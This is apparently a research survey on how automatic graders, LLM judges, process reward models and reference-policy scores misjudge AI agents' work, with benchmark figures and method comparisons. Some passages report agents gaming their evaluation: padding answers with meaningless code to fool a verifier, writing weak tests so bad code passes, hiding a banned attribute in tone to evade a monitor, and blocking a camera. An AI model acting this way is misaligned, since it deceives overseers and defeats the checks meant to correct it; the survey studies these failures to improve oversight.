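In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) measured how much good work automatic checks reject. They collected 1,302 trajectories from web agents, covering four models and five benchmarks, and experts labeled whether each run had achieved its goal. They then compared these labels with the results of the benchmarks' own rules, which look for things such as an expected answer, web address or page content.

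The rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. Experts judged about one in six of the runs that the rules passed to be failures, and the rules failed 44% of the runs that the experts judged successful. In one case, the user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but failed because the rule required exactly "Acadia National Park".

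Recall varied widely between benchmarks. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which reports the breakdown, gives 91.9% for WorkArena, a set of basic tasks on an office platform, but 53.8% for WebArena, which covers several kinds of website. Lù and colleagues' results for WebArena show what this did to the ranking of the agents:

| Agent's model | Success rate according to experts | According to rules | According to a GPT-4o judge |
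|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The rules lowered the best agent's score by 24 percentage points and the worst agent's by 4, which reduced the gap between them from 33 points to 12. They also put Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o. That reversal amounts to only a few tasks, since WebArena supplied at most 100 per agent, but the rules also reversed the two agents' order on another benchmark.

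Sometimes the answer key is wrong. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves these tasks out and lists the kinds of fault, which include wrong passenger details, ambiguous instructions and past dates that make the request impossible. Some keys contradict the airline's policy, for example by including cancellations that it forbids. The highest score is 58.8% on the full set and 83.1% on the remaining 26 tasks.

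A faulty key can also reward agents for being wrong. An agent that scores 58.8% on the full set passes about 29 tasks on average, while the best agent on the clean set passes about 22 of its 26 tasks. If both lists cover the same runs, at least seven of the first agent's passes must be on tasks with known faults. Where the key contradicts the policy, an agent can pass only by breaking the same rule the reference breaks.

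Anthropic reports a larger change on CORE-Bench, in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After the company fixed these problems and ran the model in less restrictive software, it scored 95%. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 53-point rise came from the fixes and how much from the software.

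Anthropic also describes a fault that METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its own tests. Some tasks told the agent to reach a certain score, but the grader required it to exceed that score. Models that followed the instruction failed, while models that ignored it did better.

Coding benchmarks have similar problems, even though they run the agent's code instead of comparing it with a reference. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix reported issues in real software projects, and tests check whether each fix works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explained that tests in the original SWE-bench were often too specific and could reject correct solutions. The new version was meant to fix this, but in February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that many such tests remained. The company audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found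 that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions.

This comes to at least 16% of the whole benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a flawless agent would score no more than 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI was also concerned that models may have been trained on the published solutions. This would especially help where tests are too specific, because a model that reproduces the original fix will pass, but one that writes a different, equally good fix may not.

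### Faulty keys, valid alternatives and better solutions

Three kinds of error can make a check reject good work:

- **A faulty key** is wrong by the task's own rules, such as a τ-bench key that cancels a flight against the airline's policy.
- **A valid alternative** is as good as the reference but differs from it, such as the full sentence about Acadia or a message sent through another app.
- **A better solution** improves on a reference that is correct.

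Most audits count faulty answer keys and valid alternatives, but not solutions that are better than the reference. Princeton's list of faults has no category for such solutions. In AgentRewardBench, experts recorded whether each run succeeded, caused side effects or repeated actions, so a run that did more for the user than the reference would get the same "yes" as one that only matched it. The rules' recall of 55.9% therefore shows that they reject many successful runs, but not how often agents do better than the reference.

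Better solutions are also harder to find in an audit than faulty keys. A careful reader can find a faulty key by comparing it with the task's rules, but a better solution is usually found only when an agent produces it and someone investigates why it was marked as a failure.

An author can correct a faulty key or add a valid alternative to the list of accepted answers. Adding a better solution to the list lets it pass, but only with the same mark as the reference. To give it a higher mark, the evaluator has to compare the two results and decide how much better the new one is.

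### Judges that see the reference

A language model that grades trajectories can recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence, so it avoids some of the errors that fixed rules make. But without a reference, it tends to grade too leniently. Lù and colleagues tested 12 such judges, and none had an overall precision above 70%. One agent had to buy a box of cereal but stopped after adding it to the cart, and the judge marked the purchase as made. Another opened the wrong product page and described it as the right one, and the judge accepted the description. The judges dated from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

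A reference gives the judge something to check the agent's account against. If the reference ends with a placed order, an agent that has only filled the cart has clearly not finished. The way the evaluator uses the judge also matters. Gaia2's verifier uses a language model only to check whether two pieces of text are equivalent, and ordinary code does the rest. When Froger and colleagues gave the same model all of the agent's actions and all of the criteria in a single prompt, precision fell from 0.99 to 0.53.

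Narrow questions can also help when there is no reference. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses separate judges for matters such as the quality of the plan, the choice of tools and whether each step follows from what came before. On a set of research tasks, these judges found 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked, while a single general judge found at most 154. A judge that flagged every unusual step would also find most of the errors, so agreement with people's scores matters too. On average, the judges' scores agreed with people's 73% of the time.

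Showing the judge a reference may lead it to side with the reference even when the reference is wrong. Tests of judges often cannot detect this. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) takes a reference trajectory, damages it in one of nine ways, such as changing an argument or dropping a step, and asks the judge which version is better. KC states that "the reference trajectory is always the correct one," so a judge that always preferred the version that looked most like the reference would get full marks. KC notes that extending the test to real benchmarks would require checking that their reference trajectories are correct. Gaia2's developers made a similar assumption when they tested their verifier on altered copies of the reference.

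Testing for this risk would require cases where the reference is wrong and the agent is right. The faulty tasks in τ-bench could supply some. The evaluator could show a judge the policy, a key that violates it and a trajectory that follows the policy, then count how often the judge prefers the key. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) used a similar setup to look for grading errors in the airline tasks. Its judges saw the full instructions, the agent's trajectory and the key, but not the grade, and had to say whether the run should have passed. Because they also had the policy, they could disagree with the key. A judge that sees only the reference and the agent's answer has little basis for doing so.

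A reference also doesn't protect a judge from manipulation. When Meta's researchers used an early version of Gaia2's verifier to train an agent, the agent learned to fill its answers with meaningless pieces of code. The judge accepted these answers even though it had the correct answer to compare them with. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on the style of the agent's messages.

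## Step labels from human graders and teacher models

A grader who can tell whether a step is sound doesn't need to know which steps the reference took. In process supervision, a person or a model grades each step in light of the earlier ones, so two correct solutions can both get full marks even if they share no steps.

Most of this work is on mathematics, where a language model writes out its reasoning line by line and each line counts as a step. Researchers usually train a second model, called a process reward model, to predict each step's grade, so that it can grade solutions nobody has read. An outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answers were right.

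### The first step labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two approaches. It used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step that contained a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the model could no longer reach the right solution without undoing it. A sound step that was missing from the reference would pass under this definition, although the reference showed annotators only one way to solve the problem.

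A model trained only on final answers got 23.5% of problems wrong, close to the 22.3% for a model trained on human-written solutions. But among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% of the answer-trained model's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the other model's. On a problem about how many face masks a character uses in two days, the answer-trained model reached the correct answer, 12, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

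The annotators' step labels made less difference. When a reward model chose among 96 solutions to each problem, 3.5% of the correct answers had faulty reasoning if the model was trained on step labels, compared with 4.4% if it was trained on final answers. The uncertainty in these figures is larger than the gap between them.

About six months later, OpenAI collected far more labels on harder problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. They knew the correct final answer, but the researchers withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing the labellers towards one path.

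The process reward model scores a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. To test it, the researchers generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and picked the highest-scoring one, which was correct for 78.2% of the problems. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the same method got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had different training data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same data for both.

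### Steps that are valid but hard to check

Without a reference solution, step labels are limited instead by what the grader can recognise. Lightman and colleagues told graders to pass a step only if it was correct and reasonable and contained only easily verified computations. A correct step that was hard to check therefore got the same negative label as an incorrect one.

Later projects have similar rules. Under the labelling instructions for *VersaPRM* (2025), a process reward model for several subjects, a step is bad if checking it would take extensive effort, such as detailed calculations or obscure references. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) told its human judges to fail any proof that cites a theorem too obscure to find immediately online. These rules are sensible because language models sometimes invent theorems, and a judge who can't find a theorem can't tell whether it is obscure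 or made up. But they also penalize an agent for using knowledge the grader lacks.

Multiplying the step scores lets one low score greatly reduce a solution's total. Suppose a correct solution has six steps. The reward model scores five of them at 0.98 and the sixth, which is valid but unfamiliar, at 0.4, for a total of about 0.36. A wrong solution with five steps scored at 0.98 and one plausible mistake scored at 0.7 gets about 0.63, so it would rank above the correct solution.

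The choice of training data may make this worse. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that the current reward model scored highly but that had wrong final answers. They estimated that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful. It also meant that only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached the correct final answer, so the data contained few complete examples of unusual routes that work.

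### How graders treat other correct solutions

One part of *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests whether graders accept more than one correct solution to the same problem. Process reward models averaged 95.3, open language models prompted to act as critics averaged 99.6, and people scored 96.2.

These results are less reassuring than they look because the solutions in this part of the test contain no errors, so a grader that approves everything would get full marks. One of the critics, MetaMath-13B, scored 99.5 here but between 44 and 51 in every category that did contain errors. The alternative solutions were also a language model's answers to standard problems, so they differed from the originals but were not necessarily unusual.

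Tests on harder problems show that much of this acceptance is leniency. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded 1,860 steps from leading models' solutions to recent olympiad problems. The weaker automatic graders passed nearly every step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which had scored 99.4 on PRMBench's alternative solutions, passed about 90% of the correct steps but caught only about 22% of the wrong ones (both figures are calculated from its published scores). GPT-5 was the best grader, with an average accuracy of 87% across correct and incorrect steps, though newer models may do better.

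*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) calls this leniency "overcredit bias" and attributes it partly to the training data, in which even wrong solutions usually contain many correct steps before the first serious error. Graders can also be too harsh. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes a grader that gave a low score to a correct conversion of 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10. That grader was trained on labels computed from a model's attempts to continue from each step. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a solution took a valid coordinate approach but mislabelled a point, and the grader treated everything that depended on that point as unproven.

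A reference solution can help with both kinds of mistake. The same paper found that, without a reference or marking scheme, its grader gave poor proofs an average of 1.7 points too many out of 7. Adding them also raised the marks of good proofs by 0.8 points. But a reference can bring back the single path that PRM800K's labellers avoided, depending on the instructions that come with it:

- *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), on the MathArena evaluation platform, has a model write the marking scheme from an official solution. The model must treat that solution as fully correct, and may include another approach only if the official solution mentions it.
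- *RefGrader* (2025) gives credit for alternative steps if they are complete and don't contradict key facts in the reference.
- One of the grading prompts that *QED-Nano* (2026) evaluated treats the reference as an "anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", so matching it is enough to pass but not necessary.

The second of these rules fails if the reference is wrong, because a correct solution will then contradict it. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. Five recent models marked answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions with the official solution, a deliberately false one, or none. The false solutions made the marks less accurate because the models followed them, though the models still ranked the answers in much the same order. The models also ranked the answers reasonably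 well with no solution, so the false solutions distorted judgements that the models could make without one.

Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *ConsensusBench* that labeling steps against one standard solution confuses correctness with the annotator's preferred style. They collect several models' correct solutions to each problem and use the intermediate conclusions that recur as checkpoints, about seven per problem. A new solution earns credit for each checkpoint it reaches, whatever method it uses.

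This still favours routes that resemble the common ones. In the simplest version, half of the reward depends on the final answer and half on the share of checkpoints reached. A correct solution that reaches two of six checkpoints gets 0.67, while a conventional correct solution gets 1. Another version uses the higher of the answer mark and the share of checkpoints reached. This gives full marks to every correct answer, but also to a wrong answer that reaches all the checkpoints.

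### A teacher model's probabilities as the score

Another model can grade every step without any labels. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give each possible next token a probability. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, scores each token:

score = log p(teacher) − log p(student)

Here, p(teacher) and p(student) are the probabilities the two models gave that token at that point. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The teacher is the reference policy and, unlike a stored list of steps, can grade whatever the student writes.

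Suppose the student writes a token to which it gave a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gave 0.001. With natural logarithms, the score is log(0.001/0.9), or about −6.8. The formula uses only these two probabilities, so the score is the same whether the token leads to a mistake or a discovery. A teacher that had learned from human Go players might give AlphaGo's move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000. A student that gave it 0.9 would get about −9.1 for playing it.

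The score penalises alternatives less when the teacher also gives them a reasonable probability. If the student gives a token 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.3, the score is only −0.5. The heaviest penalties go to tokens that have a high probability under the student and almost none under the teacher. These include the student's worst mistakes and any discoveries that the teacher would never have made.

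A student can't beat the teacher on this score either, because its average is never above zero and reaches zero only when its probabilities match the teacher's. In the first example, suppose there is only one other possible token, to which the student gives a probability of 0.1 and the teacher 0.999. The student gets −6.8 nine times in ten and +2.3 the rest of the time, averaging −5.9.

A student that matches its teacher perfectly also copies the teacher's mistakes. *ErrOPD* (2026) studies when this happens and argues that a student is likely to learn rare decisions slowly. The student is scored only on tokens it writes, so it gets little training on choices it rarely makes. By the same reasoning, it would also be slow to learn a good move that only the teacher makes.

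### Training a student past its teacher

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, tried to get past this ceiling by extending the change that training had made to the teacher. Their method, ExOPD, adds a second term to the score:

score = [log p(teacher) − log p(student)] + (λ − 1)[log p(teacher) − log p(start)]

The starting model is a fixed earlier one, usually the student before distillation. The second term disappears when λ = 1, and above that the student gets extra credit for tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the starting model does.

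For example, suppose there are two options, and training raised the probability of the first from 0.2 in the starting model to 0.4 in the teacher. The target for that option is 0.4 in ordinary distillation and about 0.46 with λ = 1.25.

In the main experiments, the teachers were copies of the student trained further with rewards for correct answers to maths problems or for code that passed its tests. Yang and colleagues also tried a much larger teacher. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition maths problems or three coding benchmarks.

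| Student and teacher | Student at the start | Teacher | Ordinary distillation | With λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, maths | 15.4% | 46.0% | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| Same size, coding | 52.4% | 61.2% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| 4-billion-parameter student, larger teacher, maths | 15.4% | 59.7% | 42.6% | 45.3% |
| 1.7-billion-parameter student, larger teacher, maths | 8.8% | 59.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% |

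The students passed their same-size teachers by 2.0 points in maths and 0.9 in coding. Extra training didn't account for the maths result, because another 100 steps raised the teacher's accuracy only to 46.9%. A single student trained with both teachers also beat each teacher in that teacher's subject. Extrapolation helped the students trained with the larger teacher, but they remained at least 14 points behind it.

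When the teacher and student are the same size, raising λ to 1.5 could make training unstable and reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student may be exploiting the score by favouring tokens where the teacher and the starting model differ greatly for reasons unrelated to quality. Answers also grew longer as λ increased. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (November 2026) uses the method as a baseline and keeps λ at 1.25.

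These gains don't show that the score can identify a discovery. In the earlier example, if the starting model also gave the token a probability of 0.9, setting λ to 1.25 lowers the token's score from −6.8 to −8.5. Extrapolation moves the student further in the direction the teacher has moved, so it increases the penalty on anything the teacher has learned to avoid. That direction is useful because the teacher's training rewarded correct results.

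*RISE* (2026) relies on outcomes more directly and needs no separate teacher. It trains a model on verifiable outcomes, extrapolates the resulting change beyond the trained model, and uses the extrapolated model as the teacher for the next round.

### Approving an action before its outcome

Training an agent on outcome scores can produce strategies that no grader would have suggested, but some of those strategies exploit the score. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) gives up some of the discoveries to avoid some of the exploits. In MONA, an overseer, either a person or a model, judges how useful each action is likely to be for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what happens (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025).

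Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards, so a reward can make an action taken many steps earlier more likely, even if nobody understands the connection. MONA trains the agent on each action's immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, and ignores later rewards. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that look useful to the overseer.

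Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests that bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.
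- **Deciding on loans.** A model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the rewritten version. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the rewarded decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality.
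- **Pushing boxes.** In a simple grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so that it could score with both. The MONA agent pushed in a single box.

MONA agents won't learn strategies that the overseer can't understand, whether harmful or good. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA, because its foresight surprised people. An agent can still do better than its overseer, since recognising a good plan is easier than inventing one and carrying it out.

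Their defence is that move 37 came from a game whose reward was exactly right. In a task with an imperfect reward, a strategy that nobody understands might be a discovery, or it might take the agent into unfamiliar situations where the reward no longer measures what people want. Overseers can't always tell which has happened, or even notice that they need to check. Penalising the exploits that a monitor catches may only teach a capable agent to evade the monitor, as the loan agent did. Protecting against failures that nobody would detect therefore means giving up some unexplained successes.

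How worthwhile this trade-off is depends on how much harm an exploit could do and how often unexplained strategies turn out to be good. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because the risks were still limited. Their experiments are better evidence that MONA protects against exploits than of how much is lost by giving up good strategies. In all three, the researchers had designed the strategy that the overseer would have missed to be bad, so no test offered the agent a good strategy that its overseer couldn't appreciate. MONA also doesn't prevent one-step exploits, such as flattering a user who then gives a high rating.

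An overseer can reduce the loss in performance by learning to see the value of more strategies. The agent could explain its action before the overseer decides, although it could then win approval with a misleading explanation. The overseer could also consult a research team or a prediction market. The strictest overseer would approve only actions that fit a plan they could complete themselves. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better to judge how useful an action would be if the agent continued the plan.

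Basing approval on results would allow more surprising strategies, but it can also allow the exploits to return. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's prediction with a trial run, in which a fixed copy of the model read the summary and made the decision. They then based approval on the result of that decision. The agent again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, and the fixed model's decisions came to depend on nationality.

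## Scoring a step by how well the reference policy could continue from it

An evaluator can score an agent's step by letting the reference policy finish the task from the resulting situation and measuring how well it does, instead of comparing the step with the one the reference would have taken. The trial run in the loan experiment used this method, with a fixed copy of the model as the reference. A step that differs from the reference's own gets the same score if the reference can finish equally well after it, and a higher score if the reference can finish better.

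### Value and advantage

The value under the reference, written V(s), is the result to be expected if the reference takes over in situation s. Q(s, a) is the result to be expected if the agent takes action a in that situation and the reference does everything afterwards. The advantage of the action is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means the action is better than what the reference usually does there, provided the reference takes over afterwards. The reference's own actions have an average advantage of zero. An agent can therefore score higher than the reference, which is impossible with an agreement score or a chess program's mean loss.

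In the seat-change example, suppose the reference always succeeds as long as the booking exists, so the value at the start is 1. After the agent swaps the seats in one call, the reference would see the new seat and send the confirmation, so the value is still 1 and the advantage is 0. After the other agent cancels the booking, the value is 0 and the advantage is −1. The third agent releases the old seat, sends the confirmation and stops. The reference could still have assigned a seat after the early confirmation, so the value stays at 1 until the agent stops, when it drops to 0. The matchers gave the swap and the cancellation the same score and ranked the third agent above both.

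To compute these scores, the evaluator has to restore each situation the agent reached, usually in a simulator, run the reference policy from there to the end, and score the result.

### How the advantages add up to the agent's gain

If every step has an advantage, it is natural to ask what the total means. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result now known as the performance difference lemma. It states that an agent's total gain over the reference equals the sum of its advantages under the reference, averaged over the situations the agent itself visits. Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, use the version for tasks with a fixed number of steps, T. Written in terms of results to be maximised, it is:

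J(agent) − J(reference) = E[A(s₁, a₁) + A(s₂, a₂) + … + A(s_T, a_T)]

J is a policy's expected result, and E is the average over the agent's own trajectories. Kakade and Langford's version gives less weight to later rewards, multiplying them by γ for each step of delay. It averages the advantages instead of adding them, so it also includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

The proof for a fixed number of steps, T, uses hybrid policies in which the agent takes the first t steps and the reference takes the rest. The hybrid is the reference when t = 0 and the agent when t = T. Raising t by one gives the agent one more step, which changes the expected result by the average advantage of that step. These changes add up to the difference in expected result between the two policies. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that the lemma can also be used to assign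 credit for a result to individual steps.

So an agent whose steps never have a negative advantage is at least as good as the reference. But an agent can take steps with negative advantages and still be much better overall.

### A loss of 3 followed by a gain of 8

Suppose the reference policy's expected result from the start of a task is 5. The agent opens with a step that the reference would never take and could not follow up well, so the reference's expected result from the new situation is only 2. The agent can follow it up well, and its second step secures a result of 10.

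| Point in the task | Value under the reference | Advantage of the step just taken |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | |
| After the agent's first step | 2 | −3 |
| After the agent's second step | 10 | +8 |

The advantages add up to 5, which is how much better the agent did than the reference. But a grader who looks only at the first step will mark it as a serious error. Commentators reacted in much the same way to AlphaGo's move 37, because they saw the move without the follow-up.

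The choice of test situations can hide the gain altogether. If an evaluator tests the agent on situations taken from the reference's trajectories, the test will include the opening decision, where the agent loses 3, but not the situation where it gains 8, because the reference never goes there. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch". A new policy's gain depends on the situations it visits, which may be rare under the old policy.

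The scores also assign credit oddly. The second step may be easy for anyone who planned the first, yet it gets +8 because the reference would have missed it. Suppose we instead scored each step by how well the agent would finish from it, and the agent would get 5 after the reference's usual opening. The unusual opening would then score 5 more than the usual one and get all the credit. The total is the same whichever policy finishes, but the first step's score changes from negative to positive.

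### Handing control to an expert

Developers first used these values to train agents by imitation. DAgger, the method that collects an expert's corrections, counts every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates the problem with a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to imitate, so a learner that only tries to agree with the expert may learn to drive off the cliff.

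Their alternative, AggreVaTe, trains the learner on the cost of each action if the expert takes over afterwards. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The current version of the learner performs the task up to a randomly chosen moment.
2. It tries an action.
3. The expert takes over and finishes the task, and the software records the total cost from that action onwards.
4. The developers add this record to those from earlier rounds and train the next version to choose actions with low expected costs.

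Driving off the cliff now gets a very bad score, because not even the expert can recover from it. Ross and Bagnell proved that, after enough rounds, the learner does nearly as well as the expert if some policy it can learn chooses well among the recorded actions.

The method can fail when the expert is much more skilled than the learner. In another of the paper's examples, a short, narrow road with a cliff on either side and a longer, safe road lead to the same place. The expert can drive the narrow road, so that road scores better and the learner heads for it. If no policy the learner can learn stays on the narrow road, the learner will eventually fall off, although it could have managed the safe one. The value under the reference is too high here because the reference is better than the agent at what comes next, whereas in the example with the gain of 8 it was too low because the reference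 is worse.

### Letting the learner finish too

Chang and colleagues studied references that perform worse than the learner could eventually. They proved that if a poor reference always finishes the task, the learner may settle on a policy that it could improve greatly by changing one decision. In their proof, the reference gets a loss of 1 after one opening move and slightly more than 1 after another, so the learner chooses the first. The second would have led to a much lower loss if the learner had made the later choices itself.

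Their remedy, called LOLS, randomly picks either the reference or the current learner to complete the task each time it tests an action. The researchers tried this on dependency parsing, in which a program works through a sentence and decides which other word each word depends on. Of their three references, one always made the best available choice, another did so only when the choice was obvious and otherwise chose arbitrarily, and the worst always chose arbitrarily. The table gives the share of words that the parser linked correctly after training in which the learner's own earlier choices led up to each tested decision.

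| Policy that finished the parse in training | Best reference | Mediocre reference | Worst reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90.7% | 87.1% | 75.8% |
| Either, with equal probability | 90.5% | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| Learner | 86.9% | 86.8% | 87.5% |

Mixing the two did 0.2 percentage points worse when the reference was perfect and 13.6 points better when it was useless. This strongly supports mixing when nobody knows how good the reference is, but the effect depends on the task. In an experiment on classifying network intrusions, the learner did equally well whichever policy continued from the step.

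With mixing, the unusual opening in the earlier example can score higher than the usual one, but only after the agent has learned the follow-up. If the agent always gets 10 from there, the opening is worth 6 on average, because the reference takes over half the time and gets 2. That is more than the 5 from the usual opening. If the agent still misses the follow-up more than a quarter of the time, getting 2 instead of 10, the unusual opening is worth less than 5 and again looks like a mistake. A discovery that needs two new steps is therefore hard to learn one step at a time. Chang and colleagues proved more generally that a learner that changes one decision at a time can need a number of updates exponential in the task's length to reach a policy that no single change would improve.

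### Looking several steps ahead

Another remedy is to score several steps together. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, let the learner take k steps before they apply the value under the reference. Their method, THOR, works with costs, but in terms of rewards and without discounting, the score is:

k-step advantage = rewards over the k steps + V(situation after k steps) − V(situation at the start)

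With k = 1, the score is the ordinary advantage, as in AggreVaTe. With k = 2, the example scores +5 and the opening no longer counts as an error. If k covers the whole task, the score is the final result minus a constant, so it ranks attempts in the same order as an outcome score.

Sun and colleagues proved that looking one step ahead is not enough when the value estimates are imperfect. Their proof uses two rows of situations. Each step in the top row has no penalty, each step in the bottom row has a penalty of 1, and the agent can choose either row for its next step. The estimated future penalty is slightly more than 0.5 for the top row and slightly less than 0.5 for the bottom, so a learner that looks one step ahead always chooses the bottom. If future penalties are discounted by 1% per step, its total penalty is 99, although the total could have been zero and no estimate was wrong by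 much more than 0.5. A learner that looks two steps ahead counts the next situation's actual penalty and stays in the top row.

More generally, suppose the estimates are wrong by ε. A one-step learner can then fall short of the best policy by an amount proportional to εγ/(1 − γ). With k steps, the shortfall is at most proportional to εγᵏ/(1 − γᵏ). When γ = 0.99, these expressions equal 99ε for one step, about 9.5ε for ten and about 1.5ε for fifty.

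The researchers tested THOR on simulated control tasks, using values estimated from an expert's demonstrations. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up enough speed to climb a hill, looking one step ahead did well on average. On harder tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop, THOR learned very little when it looked only one step ahead. To do well on those tasks, it needed a k of about 20% to 30% of the task's length.

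An evaluator can score a stretch of a trajectory in the same way as a single step. A longer stretch makes the score depend less on the reference's abilities, but gives less information about which step made the difference.

### Labelling steps of reasoning by completing them

With language models, values under a reference policy became a cheap substitute for human step labels. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define a good step in a maths solution as one from which the correct answer can be reached. A language model called the completer continues the solution several times from each step, and software checks each final answer. A step's hard label is 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. Its soft label is the share of attempts that succeed, so three successes in eight attempts give a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.375.

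The researchers compared this method with matching steps to reference solutions by checking how often each agreed with their hand labels for 160 steps from grade-school problems. Accepting a step if its number matched one in a reference solution gave the right label 75.0% of the time. Using a language model to check whether the step followed from one in a reference solution gave 75.6% at best. Completing the solution four times from each step gave 85.0%. The sample is small and the problems are easy, but this is a direct comparison between the two kinds of score.

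The labels were also useful for choosing answers. When a reward model trained on them picked from 256 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, it chose a correct one 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for taking the most common answer. The advantage over the most common answer disappeared after Wang and colleagues used these rewards to improve a smaller model. Picking from that model's solutions with the same reward model gave 41.1%, while taking the most common answer gave 42.3%. They suggested that the reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved model.

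A completer can reject a good step if it can't reliably finish from it. Suppose a step is valid but unfamiliar, and the completer reaches the right answer from it only one time in twenty. All eight of its attempts would fail about two-thirds of the time, giving the step a hard label of 0. More attempts would make the step more likely to be accepted, but they would also give the completer more chances to reach the right answer from a wrong step. In the test on 160 steps, a larger completer's hard labels were 86% accurate with four attempts and became less accurate with more.

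Soft labels have a different problem when there are few attempts. If the true chance of success is 50%, a label based on eight attempts is typically off by about 18 percentage points. An advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so its typical error is about 25 points. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) argues that developers should train reward models on the counts themselves, such as three successes in eight attempts, rather than treating 0.375 as the true value.

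More attempts reduce this random error, but the label still measures the completer's ability. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a reward model trained on these labels learns only the completer's chance of reaching the correct answer.

### Whether a good step is correct or promising

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) think that using the chance of success as a measure of correctness is a mistake. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained graders on labels from completions, from a language model acting as a judge, and from the people who labelled PRM800K. They then tested whether the graders could find the first error in a solution, or recognise that there was none. The table gives the results for olympiad problems and a combined score, F1, averaged over four sets of problems.

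| Source of the training labels | First errors found (olympiad) | Correct solutions accepted (olympiad) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, Math-Shepherd's data | 7.4% | 93.8% | 28.9 |
| Completions, Qwen's data | 12.7% | 41.3% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge, Qwen's data | 24.7% | 97.1% | 46.5 |
| People | 35.7% | 87.3% | 56.5 |

The grader trained on Qwen's completions accepted 91% of correct solutions to grade-school problems but rejected more than half of the correct olympiad solutions, probably because the completers often failed on hard problems even when the steps so far were right. The judge labelled the same solutions without having to finish them, and the grader trained on its labels accepted nearly all the correct ones.

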